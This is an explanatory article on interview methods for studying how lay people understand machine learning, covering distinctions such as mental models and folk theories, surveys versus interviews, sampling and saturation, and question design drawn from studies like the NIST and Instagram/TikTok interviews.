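# Interview methods for studying how lay people understand machine learning

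## What lay understanding of machine learning means and why researchers use interviews

Lay understanding of machine learning is what people with no training or job in AI believe about where systems that learn from data are used, what they can do, how they turn inputs into outputs and why companies build them. Lay people are often experienced users. In *Americans and AI* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use chatbots, and presumably few of them have studied how one works. Researchers investigate these beliefs with surveys and with semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but may reorder them and follow up on answers. The interview studies tend to be small, often with around twenty participants.

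### Machine learning in one example

Machine learning means building a system by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Suppose a developer wants a program that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs. Handwritten rules about ears and whiskers fail on photos where the ears are folded or the whiskers are blurred. The developer instead gathers a few thousand photos, and people label each one "cat" or "dog". The program contains many adjustable numbers that together turn the pixels of a photo into two scores, one for each label. These numbers start out arbitrary, so the scores do too. For each photo, a training procedure compares the scores with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the scores closer to the label. After many passes through the photos, the scores agree with the labels on most of them. The result is a classifier, a model that assigns an input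 to categories and gives each category a score. For a new photo it might output 0.93 for "cat" and 0.07 for "dog".

Nobody wrote a rule for cats, so nobody can point to the line of code behind the 0.93. A photo of a fox will also get scores for "cat" and "dog", since this classifier has no other categories. If most of the cats in the training photos sat on sofas, the scores may depend partly on the sofas. *Perceptions of Machine Learning*, by Harandi, Crowston and colleagues, describes a working classifier that behaves similarly. It sorts images of noise from gravitational-wave detectors into 22 known classes or "none of the above", with a likelihood for each class. Some of its mistakes came from mislabeled training images, and the developers had to retrain it on corrected ones.

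Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on large language models, which developers fit to very large amounts of text. Given a prompt, the model builds a reply one fragment at a time, each time scoring the possible next fragments and picking one that is likely to follow.

### Five things a study may be after

A study of "what people understand about AI" may examine awareness, capability beliefs, mental models, folk theories or attitudes. Long and Magerko drew similar distinctions in *What is AI Literacy?*, where they reviewed 150 documents and organized the findings under separate headings for what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how they perceive it.

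Awareness is knowing that AI is in use at all. It is hard to measure because people can report only the AI they have noticed. When Pew Research Center asked Americans for their impression of how often they interact with AI, 36% said several times a day or more. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on what each respondent counts as AI. Ten percent were not sure whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results.

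A capability belief is what a person thinks an AI system can or cannot do. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 200 US adults rated the abilities of current AI agents after seeing short definitions and pictures of chatbots and robots. The pictures make the ratings easier to compare, but they also prompt people to think of particular kinds of agent. Scoring such beliefs as right or wrong requires an answer key tied to a specific date, because AI abilities change. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge. A researcher who marked answers against that statement today would penalise some of the better-informed participants.

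A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system turns inputs into outputs, and it is tested by how well the person can predict what the system will do. It can leave out the system's internals. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who use a refrigerator's controls without knowing its thermodynamics. In the paper's experiment, 1,250 participants saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without being told anything about the algorithm, they then had to say which of two new posts it would rank higher. They predicted well when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it roughly as they would have themselves, even when a large language model produced the ranking. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy dropped close to chance, even for some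 very simple algorithms that only counted terms.

A folk theory is an informal explanation of a system, and it can include guesses about its makers' motives. Researchers who collect folk theories, as the early studies of news-feed algorithms did, care more about how people perceive the system than about whether their theories are correct. Folk theories also influence whom people blame. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, participants' explanations shaped whether they held the model, its designers or themselves responsible.

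Researchers do not clearly distinguish mental models from folk theories. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed ChatGPT users and sorted their accounts of how it produces a reply into three "mental models": magic (four people), a super searcher (eight) and a stochastic parrot, a system that strings likely words together (six). Believing that ChatGPT is magic doesn't help a person predict anything in particular, so it seems closer to a folk theory, or to having no theory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people to draw where their data went while they booked a hotel through ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The drawings record what participants pictured. A researcher would also have to ask them for predictions to find out whether that picture helps them predict what the system does.

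Finally, an attitude is how a person feels about AI or the companies behind it. Using AI does not necessarily mean feeling positive about it. Most US adults under 30 use chatbots, yet in Pew's survey about half of that age group expected AI to affect society negatively, a larger share than in any older group.

An invented participant shows how much these five can differ within one person. Marta, a bookkeeper, uses a chatbot daily at work to draft payment reminders. She knows that the chatbot is AI but has never considered that her phone's camera app might run a classifier, so her awareness is partial. Her capability beliefs are sound: the chatbot writes a courteous letter faster than she does, and it cannot know which clients have paid unless she tells it. She also predicts its mistakes well. If she forgets to give a due date, she expects the chatbot to make up a plausible one instead of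 asking, and it usually does. But her explanation is wrong. She thinks that the chatbot copies each reminder from a store of other customers' letters, and that the made-up date comes from the original letter. She says the company set it up this way because copying is cheap, and she dislikes the company for it.

In *How do people think AI works?*, the education researcher Mishra (2026) discusses a poll that asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Only 28% correctly answered that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, while 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Marta would probably choose the database answer and be counted as someone who does not understand chatbots. But a prediction test like the one Popowski and colleagues ran might put her near the top, at least for payment reminders. Her wrong theory also leads her to leave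 clients' names out of her prompts, for fear that they will turn up in a stranger's letter. Neither her poll answer nor her skill at prediction would explain why she does this.

### What interviews find and what surveys find

A survey with fixed answers would miss Marta's theory about other people's letters unless whoever wrote the options had thought of it. Fixed options can miss much of what people would say. Salganik's *Wiki surveys*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One version of the question offered five answers, including high income and chances for advancement, and the other let people answer in their own words. Nearly 60% of the answers to the open version were not among the five.

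People also tend to choose answers from a list when they are given one. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which issue had mattered most to voters. When the economy was on a list of options, 58% chose it, compared with 35% who named it when they had to come up with their own answer. The share who gave an answer that wasn't on the list was 8% with the list and 43% without it. Lay people who have never wondered how a chatbot works are presumably even easier to lead than voters recalling a recent vote, since a plausible option may be the first explanation they have come across.

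An open survey question can partly show what respondents mean by "AI". *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) includes the complaint that an earlier Pew survey of the public and experts did not establish this. In February 2026, Pew asked what type of AI first comes to mind and coded the replies: 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 3% search engines and 2% social media, while 16% gave answers that fitted none of the named categories. So two people who agree that AI is advancing too quickly may be thinking of quite different kinds of AI. But respondents answered in a few words, and nobody followed up. Someone who wrote "search engines" may know that search companies now place AI summaries above their results, or may think that a chatbot is a search engine. An interviewer could find out with one probe, a follow-up question about what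 the participant has just said.

Probes also bring out people's reasons. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that people with a computing background or long experience of chatbots treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices were frightened by the same kind of reply because they thought the model had acted of its own accord. A survey question about trust might record a lower score for the novices without showing why. The interviews in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) also brought up considerations and arguments that a comprehensive set of standard questions had missed.

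Fixed-answer questions also tend to hide confusion. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* attributed something like a mind to the chatbot even while they recognised that it was a statistical system. If a respondent in that position has to choose between "it follows patterns" and "it has intentions", the researcher will see a settled view where there was none. In an interview, the respondent can express both views, and the researcher can report the contradiction as a finding.

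Interviews cannot show how common a view is. Of the 18 people whom Zhang and colleagues sorted, eight (44%) thought of ChatGPT as a super searcher. The similarity to the 45% in the poll that Mishra discusses means little, because even if the 18 were a random sample of users, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 70%. Pew's sample of 5,119 has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. A survey that large can also compare groups and track change. For example, the share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, though Pew dropped a short explanation of AI from the question in the last round.

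The two figures for the economy show that survey percentages also need careful interpretation. The polling blog Mystery Pollster quotes Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, who concluded from similar experiments in 1987 that open and closed questions can both mislead. They advised researchers to stop trying to measure opinion in absolute terms and instead describe changes over time and differences between groups. By that reasoning, the poll's 45% is weak evidence that nearly half the public believes in a database, but its finding that college graduates chose the correct answer more often than people without degrees is more reliable.

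Interviews also have drawbacks. Pew warns that people are more inclined to agree with a statement, and to give answers that make them look good, when an interviewer is present. This is a problem when the subject is technical, because few participants want to seem ignorant. For this reason, and because interviews and surveys each miss things the other can catch, it often makes sense to ask a few people open questions first and then turn their common answers into options for a larger survey. Pew describes pilot studies of this kind. Surveys about AI seldom involve the public so early. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with a median of 607 participants, and found that in 38 of them participants had given no feedback at the design stage.

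### A study of Instagram and TikTok users

Some questions need an interview because the researchers want to show participants something and see how they interpret it. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) studied what social media users believe about machine learning in their apps, how they react to seeing it at work, and whether their understanding and behaviour change afterwards. In June and July 2024 they interviewed 21 US adults in person on a university campus, for 48 to 82 minutes each (64 on average). The study had five phases. The interviewer first asked about the participant's favourite apps and habits, and then about what the participant already understood machine learning or AI to be. In the third phase, participants trained a small image classifier during a short lesson. The interviewer then demonstrated two real models, one from TikTok and one from Instagram,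 and participants tried them out. In the last phase, the researchers asked about changes, both at the end of the interview and in a short survey sent two weeks after the final interview.

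## Choosing participants and deciding how many to interview

Researchers who interview a few dozen people usually choose those they expect to learn the most from, rather than sampling at random. Methodologists call this purposive sampling. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) describes it as selecting cases rich in relevant information. In a study of lay beliefs about AI, a useful participant need not know much about the subject, since someone who has never wondered how a chatbot works may hold the beliefs the researchers want to study.

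### Whom to recruit

Age, education and use of AI are the obvious characteristics to vary among participants, because each probably affects their answers, as education seemed to in the poll that Mishra discusses. A researcher who interviews twenty graduates in their twenties who all use chatbots daily may keep hearing the same three explanations and conclude that there are only three.

One safeguard is to set minimums before recruiting. For 24 interviews, a researcher might want at least eight people without a degree, eight over 50 and eight who have hardly ever used a chatbot. One person can count towards several minimums, but the researcher needs to check how much the groups overlap. If the eight people without degrees are also the eight over 50, the researcher cannot even guess whether an unusual answer is related to schooling or to age.

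Researchers can make these choices using a screening survey, a short questionnaire that volunteers fill in beforehand. The survey should also establish that the volunteers are lay people. Asking "Have you ever taken a course in machine learning, or had a job that involved building AI systems?" works better than asking whether they are experts, since a student who has taken two such courses may not claim to be one. Asking how often people used a chatbot last week is more informative than asking how good they are with technology. Mixing these questions with others about phones and apps helps hide the topic of the study. An invitation to a study of "how AI works" appeals to people who already like the subject, and gives others time to read about it before the interview.

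West and colleagues sent their screening survey through a university's mass email service and offered $30 for the interview. Of the 849 people who filled in the survey, 831 were eligible, and the researchers interviewed 21. Respondents had to be at least 18, use Instagram or TikTok, and be comfortable with an in-person interview, since they would try out the models during the session. The researchers made one exception for P18, a Facebook user who didn't actively use either app. During the interview, P18 mentioned wanting an Instagram account to keep up with a child's sports. Because the paper reports the exception, readers can set P18's answers aside if they think it matters.

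The choice of email list and the selection of 21 people from the 831 shaped the sample much more than the eligibility rules, which removed only 18 people. The researchers chose people who used social media on their phones, and balanced them by age, gender, frequency of social media use and tech-savviness. They largely succeeded on age and gender. They interviewed eleven men, seven women and three non-binary people, and five of the 21 were 46 or older. But 19 of the 21 had a degree, and 12 had a postgraduate one. The two without a degree were both aged 18 to 25 and may well have still been studying for one. The sample may therefore have included nobody who had finished their education without a degree, although most American adults have done so.

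Balancing for tech-savviness did not help with this. The researchers measured it by asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they considered themselves tech-savvy and that others did. People presumably answer by comparing themselves with those around them, so a doctoral student surrounded by programmers may give themselves a low rating. The five participants with the lowest score, 2, all had degrees, and two had a master's. The paper's exclusion criteria also do not rule out people who had studied or worked with machine learning.

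The university list was convenient and cheap, and it produced 40 times as many volunteers as the study needed. A pool that large is still limited by who is on the list, but it gives researchers room to choose. If 5% of the 831 volunteers had been people who had no degree and were not in higher education, the researchers would have had about 40 of them to pick from. If there had been none, a notice in a public library or a local Facebook group would have reached some, and they could still have come to campus for the interview. Evening and weekend appointments would also have made it easier for people who cannot leave work for an hour to take part.

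How much a skew toward highly educated participants matters depends on the claim. If even highly educated users did not know what an app's model was doing, less educated users probably did not know either. The skew is a bigger problem for a list of the explanations that users give, because people missing from the sample may have explanations that no participant mentioned.

### The chance of hearing a view at least once

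The number of interviews determines how likely the researchers are to come across a view that few people hold. Suppose that a share *p* of the population would express a certain view if interviewed. A participant drawn at random then fails to express it with probability 1 − *p*. If the participants are independent of one another, the probability that none of *n* people expresses it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of hearing the view at least once is everything that remains:

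1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10% of people would express a view, the chance that none of 21 participants mentions it is 0.9^21, or about 0.11, so the researchers have an 89% chance of hearing it. If 5% would express it, the chance of hearing it is 66%.

Participants may not voice every view they hold, however. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, breaks the probability of observing a piece of information into three parts: whether the source has it, whether the source is willing and able to reveal it, and whether the researcher notices it. A participant may believe that employees of a social media company look through her photos but keep quiet because it sounds paranoid. If only half of the people who hold a view voice it, *p* halves. The chance of hearing the view from at least one of 21 people then drops from 89% to 66% if 10% of people hold it, and from 66% to 41% if 5% do.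 If the interviewer also misses one mention in five, the chance for the view held by 10% falls to 58%.

| Share of people who would voice the view | 12 interviews | 21 interviews | 40 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 72% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 46% | 66% | 87% |
| 2.5% | 26% | 41% | 64% |

Going from 21 participants to 40 at the rates of the West study would have added $570 in payments, 20 hours of interviews, and the work of checking and coding 19 more transcripts. Good probing can achieve as much with less money and time. If 5% of people hold a view but only half of them voice it, the chance of hearing it in 21 interviews is 41%. If better probing persuades all of them to voice it, the chance rises to 66%, slightly more than 40 interviews would achieve without the better probing.

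A single mention may also be a slip of the tongue or a misunderstanding, so researchers may want to hear a view more than once. Fugard and Potts (2015) offer a tool for this in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*. Researchers enter how common the rarest theme of interest is, how many instances of it they need, and how sure they want to be of finding them. To have an 80% chance of hearing a theme at least twice when 10% of people would express it, a study needs 29 participants. With 21, the chance is about 64%.

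All these figures assume random sampling, which interview studies rarely use. In practice, *p* is the share among the people recruitment reaches, which can differ greatly from the share in the population. If 10% of adults would express a view but only 2% of the people on a university's email list would, the chance of hearing it at least once in interviews with 21 people from the list is 35%, not 89%. Snowball recruitment, in which participants bring in their friends, also breaks the assumption of independence, because friends may have picked up their ideas about AI from each other.

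Choosing participants deliberately can also reduce the number needed. Van Rijnsoever simulated 1,100 populations of 5,000 sources each and counted how many sources a researcher would need to find every piece of information once. When there were 101 pieces and the average source held less than a tenth of them, random sampling generally took more than 1,000 sources. About 46 were enough if every source added something new, but that count leaves out the sources the simulation discarded because they added nothing. An interviewer usually has to talk to a participant for an hour to find out that they have nothing new to say, so the real reduction would be smaller.

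Critics object to the whole calculation. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, point out that researchers who let themes develop from the interviews cannot know beforehand what the themes will be, let alone how common they are. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, call the tool's logic quantitative and at odds with exploratory research. They fear that funders and reviewers will use it to judge sample sizes. Fugard and Potts present it as a planning aid rather than a requirement to follow mechanically. Used that way, it is helpful even when *p* is a guess, because it shows how easily a dozen interviews can miss a minority view.

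### Stopping when nothing new turns up

Many researchers stop interviewing when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. Several teams have tried to find out when that usually happens by going back through finished studies and noting in which interview each theme first appeared.

The best-known test dates from 2006. Guest and colleagues recount that it found 114 themes in 60 in-depth interviews with female sex workers in West Africa. The first six interviews contained 70% of the themes, and the first twelve contained 92%. Researchers have cited this result ever since to defend samples of twelve. But the test had the advantages of fairly similar participants, narrow aims, and similar questions for everyone. A study of what the public believes about AI might also ask everyone similar questions, but its participants would be more varied and its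 aims broader.

Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, examined five studies for the US Food and Drug Administration, each with 30 to 70 online interviews of patients or health professionals. Topics included drug labels and the choice of treatments. Researchers needed 15 to 23 interviews to reach 90% of the codes, the labels they put on passages of transcript. The last codes did not appear until the final interview or a few before it. Most late codes marked points within topics the researchers already knew about, but more of them stood for new ideas in the study that combined patients with two very different conditions.

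Squire and colleagues advise larger samples when the interview guide is loose, when the codes come from the data instead of a prepared list, and when participants know less about the subject. Interviews about machine learning often meet all three conditions. In the five studies, by contrast, participants knew their own illnesses or work well, and interviewers mostly kept to scripted follow-up questions. A sample of 15 to 23 is therefore more likely to be too small than too large for a study of lay beliefs about AI.

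Both tests share a weakness. They measure progress against the total number of themes or codes in the finished study, so every study reaches 100% at its last interview, however much it has missed. The total is also unknown while interviewing is still going on. In 2020, Guest and colleagues proposed a rule that avoids both problems. The researcher makes three choices:

- The base size is the number of early interviews whose themes serve as the yardstick.
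- The run length is the number of later interviews checked together for new themes.
- The new-information threshold is the share of new themes, relative to the base, that is low enough to stop.

Their worked example has a base size of four, a run length of two and a threshold of 5%. The first four interviews produce 17, 8, 5 and 7 new themes, 37 in all. The fifth adds four themes, the sixth three, the seventh one and the eighth none. Successive runs overlap by one interview:

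| Run | New themes | Share of the 37 base themes |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 19% |
| Interviews 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% |
| Interviews 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3% |

The last run falls below 5%, so the researcher stops after eight interviews. The researcher would report this as 6+2, meaning saturation came at the sixth interview and two more confirmed it. With a threshold of zero, the same invented data would have required twelve interviews, reported as 10+2. Four more themes still turned up in interviews thirteen through twenty.

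Guest and colleagues tested the rule on three real sets of interviews, drawing 10,000 random resamples from each and shuffling the order. Using the 5% threshold and runs of two typically meant stopping after six interviews in two of the sets and eight or nine in the third, not counting the two that confirmed the stopping point. Those interviews covered about 78% of all the themes in each of the first two sets, but only 62% to 64% in the third, a more varied group of women in Kenya and South Africa. A threshold of zero and runs of three raised the third set's figure to 76%, after 16 interviews and three to confirm. For a sample that deliberately mixes ages and levels of education, the stricter settings make more sense, and each group is worth checking separately.

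Bad interviewing can also produce saturation. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, warn that superficial interviews with few probes run out of new themes quickly, and that researchers may wrongly conclude that they have done enough interviews. Suppose an interviewer asks how TikTok chooses videos, and each participant replies "the algorithm". If she moves on every time, the study will saturate after a handful of interviews. If she instead asks what an algorithm is, one person might describe a team of employees, another a list of rules, and a third something that listens through the microphone.

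Understanding a theme also takes more interviews than hearing it for the first time. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a study by Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi in which nine interviews were enough to identify the range of issues, but it took 16 to 24 before further interviews stopped adding nuances. The microphone theory might come up in the third interview, but finding out whether people mean constant recording, a search for certain keywords or just a feeling that the adverts are too accurate would take many more.

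### The case against saturation

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, argue that saturation does not fit reflexive thematic analysis, the approach they developed and West and colleagues used. The criterion of "no new themes" makes sense only if the themes are already in the transcripts, but in reflexive analysis the researcher develops them by interpreting what people said. Codes can split, merge, change their meaning or disappear as the researcher's understanding deepens, so there is no fixed list to exhaust. A researcher who returns to the same 21 transcripts with a different question may well develop a new theme without interviewing anyone else.

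Braun and Clarke also think that the tests of saturation make it look easier to reach than it is. Most of these studies used structured questions and a fixed codebook, with broad codes such as "cleanliness of facilities". Some took their themes from the interview questions themselves. If a researcher asks every participant about privacy and then counts "privacy" as a theme, it will appear in the first interview. Braun and Clarke accept that saturation can make sense when the questions are concrete, the participants are similar and the codes are broad. They suspect that researchers often invoke it afterwards to justify a sample size they had already chosen to fit their time and money. Some invoke it because reviewers insist. A widely used checklist for reporting interview studies includes an item on whether the authors discussed saturation.

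*Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016) proposes information power as an alternative way to decide how many people to interview. The more relevant information participants supply, the fewer of them a study needs. Information power depends on five factors, each of which has a fairly clear meaning in a study of beliefs about AI.

The number of participants a study needs depends first on its aim. Finding out whether TikTok users expect the camera to analyse their faces takes fewer people than finding out what the public thinks AI can do. A study also needs fewer people when sample specificity is high, meaning that participants' experience closely matches the aim. West and colleagues increased it by recruiting people who used the two apps. Established theory also reduces the number. A researcher who already knows that some people think of ChatGPT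 as a super searcher can quickly see whether a new answer is a variant of that idea, while a researcher with no theory needs more cases to find a pattern. Fewer interviews are needed when the dialogue is good, which depends on the interviewer's skill and on whether participants feel free to speculate about something they don't understand. Finally, the number depends on the analysis strategy, since three people are enough for following how each person's reasoning changes over an hour, but comparing graduates with non-graduates requires enough people in each group.

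For the West study, a small sample could be justified because participants had used the apps and talked for an hour on average, but the exploratory aim and the comparison across all participants would justify a larger one. Information power gives no rule for weighing these considerations, so one sensible researcher could use it to defend 12 interviews and another to defend 40. It can also skew the choice of lay participants. Talkative, well-informed people supply more material per hour, but a researcher who favours them for that reason will miss the people who find the subject baffling.

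Defenders of numerical guidance reply that researchers misuse the numbers because the evidence behind them is incomplete, not because the idea is wrong. Wutich and colleagues call for more tests with different topics, samples and styles of questioning. For now, they recommend different minimums for different goals. Nine interviews may be enough to list the common themes, but they suggest 24 to understand what the themes mean to people and 20 to 40 per site to compare cultures. They concede that a list of themes seldom advances a field by itself. They found little or no guidance on numbers for reflexive thematic analysis.

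Such figures can easily mislead. Their review cites Squire and colleagues for the estimate that online interviews may need 30 to 67 participants to reach saturation, but that range is for finding every code. The range for finding 90% of the codes, which is closer to the review's definition of saturation, is 15 to 23.

There is also a practical argument for setting a number in advance, because funders and ethics committees want one before they approve a study. Braun and Clarke accept this and suggest proposing a provisional range, then settling the final number during the interviews according to how rich the material is. The two sides are therefore closer in practice than in theory, but they still disagree about whether a theme is something that two researchers could independently find and count.

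How to choose a sample size for studying beliefs about AI depends on the theme. Two careful readers will usually agree on whether an interviewee said that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. For a list of such beliefs, the detection formula and a saturation rule are both reasonable. A theme such as "people accept data collection because they feel they have no choice" depends more on interpretation, and counting new codes cannot show that it is complete. Researchers who report both kinds of result need to justify their sample size separately for each.

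### How often researchers justify the number

Many researchers do not justify in print how many people they interviewed. West and colleagues, for example, give no reason for their sample size of 21 in their account of recruitment. For *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?* (2026), de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues collected 427 interview papers published between 2016 and 2025. The average was 17 participants, and the most common range was 13 to 24. The team has so far checked the reasons for these numbers in only 14 papers, chosen to cover small and large samples. Most explained why certain people were picked, but few explained why that many were enough. Only four discussed saturation, and two of those used grounded theory, an approach in which researchers build a theory while still collecting data. Fourteen papers are too few for a reliable rate, but larger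 reviews in other fields found similar gaps. Vasileiou and colleagues found a justification in 28% of 214 health studies. Saturation was the most common justification, but the researchers who claimed it did not show evidence from their own interviews. Elmholdt, Gill and Nielsen's *How many interviews do I need?* (2026) found that 84% of 562 management studies gave no explicit justification.

The usual number of interviews in a field seems to depend a lot on custom. The median was 46 in the management studies but 15 in the health psychology journal that Vasileiou and colleagues examined. Elmholdt and colleagues found at most a weak link between the number of interviews and the method, and they recall a journal editor telling them that manuscripts rarely had fewer than 50. Following the custom in her field may well help a researcher get published.

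Elmholdt and colleagues also examined 60 papers that explained their sampling well. These papers typically described starting with exploratory interviews, then narrowing recruitment, and finally deciding to stop. A study of AI beliefs could follow the same course. After four pilot interviews, the researchers might find that people who never use chatbots give the most unexpected answers, and recruit more of them. They might stop when three interviews in a row with such people, and three with regular users, have added no new explanation. The write-up should also give the date of the interviews. One of the four software papers that discussed saturation said that it had not been reached, and argued that it might not last anyway, because the hackers under study kept changing their behaviour. Beliefs about AI may change just as fast when a new product comes out. If the researchers stopped at 21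 interviews because they could afford only 21, they can say so and name the groups they would have interviewed next.

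## Asking people what they already believe about AI

Baseline answers are what participants say before the researchers have taught or shown them anything. The interviewer has only one chance to collect them, because once she mentions that a chatbot builds its reply a word at a time, she cannot find out whether the participant already knew. Participants can also pick up ideas from the questions. Someone who is asked "Do you worry that your phone listens to you?" learns that other people worry about it, and may start to worry too.

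### Question order in the NIST study

Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection of Its Creators*, interviewed 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. Most of the team worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute. Both groups answered the same questions, except that the experts first described their work. The guide that Jensen and colleagues published covers nine topics:

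1. What the participant thinks of on hearing "AI"
2. What people use AI for today, what it does well and badly, and whether the participant's own apps and devices use it
3. What the participant is comfortable with AI doing
4. Whether the participant trusts AI, and what would change that
5. What AI will be able to do in the future, and when
6. Whether it will affect people and society for better or worse, with follow-ups on worries, data privacy, ethical AI and hopes
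7. One word and one image for AI
8. The participant's own definition of AI
9. Anything else

Asking first what AI brings to mind lets the interviewer hear people's associations before giving any examples, but what they read before the interview can still influence their answers. The email inviting people to take part in NIST's *AI Perceptions Interviews* named the topic. In an earlier version of the guide, which NIST filed in 2022, participants complete a questionnaire before the interview. It asks them to tick products on a list that includes cars with automatic braking and virtual assistants such as Alexa. A participant who has just ticked "virtual assistant" may well say "Alexa" when asked what AI brings to mind. Researchers can avoid this by leaving such lists until after the interview.

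The question about present uses then steers people away from science fiction. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes research at the University of Texas on people who think films and television portray AI realistically. They were more likely to imagine AIs as emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than as surveillance tools or threats to jobs. Someone who starts with a film robot in mind could keep talking about film robots for half an hour. Asking what AI does today lets them talk about something else, or shows that they have nothing else in mind.

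Questions about AI's strengths and weaknesses come before questions about trust and worries, so that feelings are less likely to affect the answers about capabilities. A participant who has just described a fear of surveillance may list mostly frightening abilities. Questions about the present also come before questions about the future, which makes it easier to tell whether someone who says AI "can" drive a lorry means now or in ten years.

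The questions about privacy and ethics come late because these are the researchers' own topics, and by then participants have had several chances to raise them unprompted. Jensen and colleagues report that ethics and humanness were central ideas in both groups, where humanness means the traits that people think set humans apart from other intelligent actors. The finding about humanness is more informative, because the guide doesn't ask what sets humans apart and participants seem to have made that comparison themselves. The researchers were bound to hear about ethics, since the guide includes a question about ethical AI.

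The team also found that the public and the experts saw AI in similar ways but described it slightly differently. The groups were more alike than their labels suggest, since 20 of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree and 11 rated their knowledge of AI as moderate, as did five of the experts.

Participants give their own definition near the end of the interview. In the 2022 version, they gave it straight after the first association. An early definition is closer to a baseline, but being asked for one can feel like an exam, and participants who struggle may be guarded for the rest of the hour. Those who do give a definition may try to stay consistent with it. Asking late seems better for lay people, as long as the researchers treat the answer as the participant's summary of the conversation, because earlier questions about trust, privacy and ethics may have influenced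 it.

Early in the interview, West and colleagues asked participants whether they had heard of machine learning and what they thought it meant. They asked those who hadn't heard of it about AI instead, and asked those who knew both terms to explain the difference. Starting with "Have you heard of it?" makes it easy to say no. Asking for the difference is riskier, because people who have never thought about it may make one up.

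Interviewers in the NIST study sometimes departed from the printed order because participants often raised a topic before the interviewer reached it. Only the transcript shows which answers came before which prompts.

### Wording

"Do you trust AI?" is hard to answer for someone who trusts a map app and distrusts a medical chatbot. The interviewer also can't tell which AI the answer is about. *What Do You Think About AI?* reports a survey of 3,513 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT but only 18% knew that AI might help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The survey team asked about specific applications for this reason. An interviewer can first leave "AI" undefined to hear what people take it to mean, and then ask about particular uses.

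"How does it work?" can also be understood as a request for instructions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks this while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know what to do, not how short-range radio waves work. A participant may likewise explain how ChatGPT works by saying that you type a question and it answers. The question "What happens after you press send and before the reply appears?" is harder to misread.

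Testing the questions on a few people first will catch some of these problems. According to NIST's *Supporting Statement* (2022), six AI experts, two survey experts and two specialists in qualitative methods reviewed the questions, and the team then tested them on two non-experts and two experts. For a study of lay people, it would make sense to use fewer expert reviewers and test the questions on more lay people. An AI expert can check whether a question is technically accurate, but will have trouble telling how someone outside the field will understand it.

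### Getting past slogans

Even well-worded general questions often produce slogans, such as "it's all algorithms" or "it knows everything about you". The simplest remedy is to ask for a recent example: "Tell me about the last time you used a chatbot. What did you type?" Someone who said that chatbots know everything may then describe one that got the opening hours of the local swimming pool wrong. The last occasion may not be typical, though. People who have never used a chatbot can instead describe watching someone else use one.

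Drawing makes people specify details that they could leave out of a spoken description. When Wang and colleagues had participants draw where their data went, participants had to decide where each arrow started and ended. Drawing can also reveal misunderstandings that a fluent description hides. People who sketch a bicycle from memory often run the chain around both wheels, which would require the chain to stretch whenever the rider turns, yet they could probably say without hesitation that the chain makes the bicycle move. However, people also draw what they have seen in pictures. A cloud labelled "AI" may stand for a data centre or for nothing in particular, so the interviewer needs to ask what each part is and what travels along each line.

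Card sorting works well with participants who say little. The interviewer hands over a dozen cards, each naming something a chatbot might do, such as "remember what you told it last week" or "know whether its answer is true". The participant sorts them into "can", "can't" and "not sure" and talks about the difficult ones. Since everyone sorts the same cards, the results are easy to compare. But the cards can suggest ideas to participants, so they should come after the open questions about what chatbots can do.

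In a scenario, the interviewer takes the participant through a concrete situation and asks what is happening at each point. West and colleagues did this with Instagram. The interviewer used the study's phone to demonstrate four moments: opening a photo, editing it, using a face filter, and the time after posting. Participants said which moments they believed involved AI, and why. Ten chose all four and eleven chose only some. Only one of those eleven included opening the photo.

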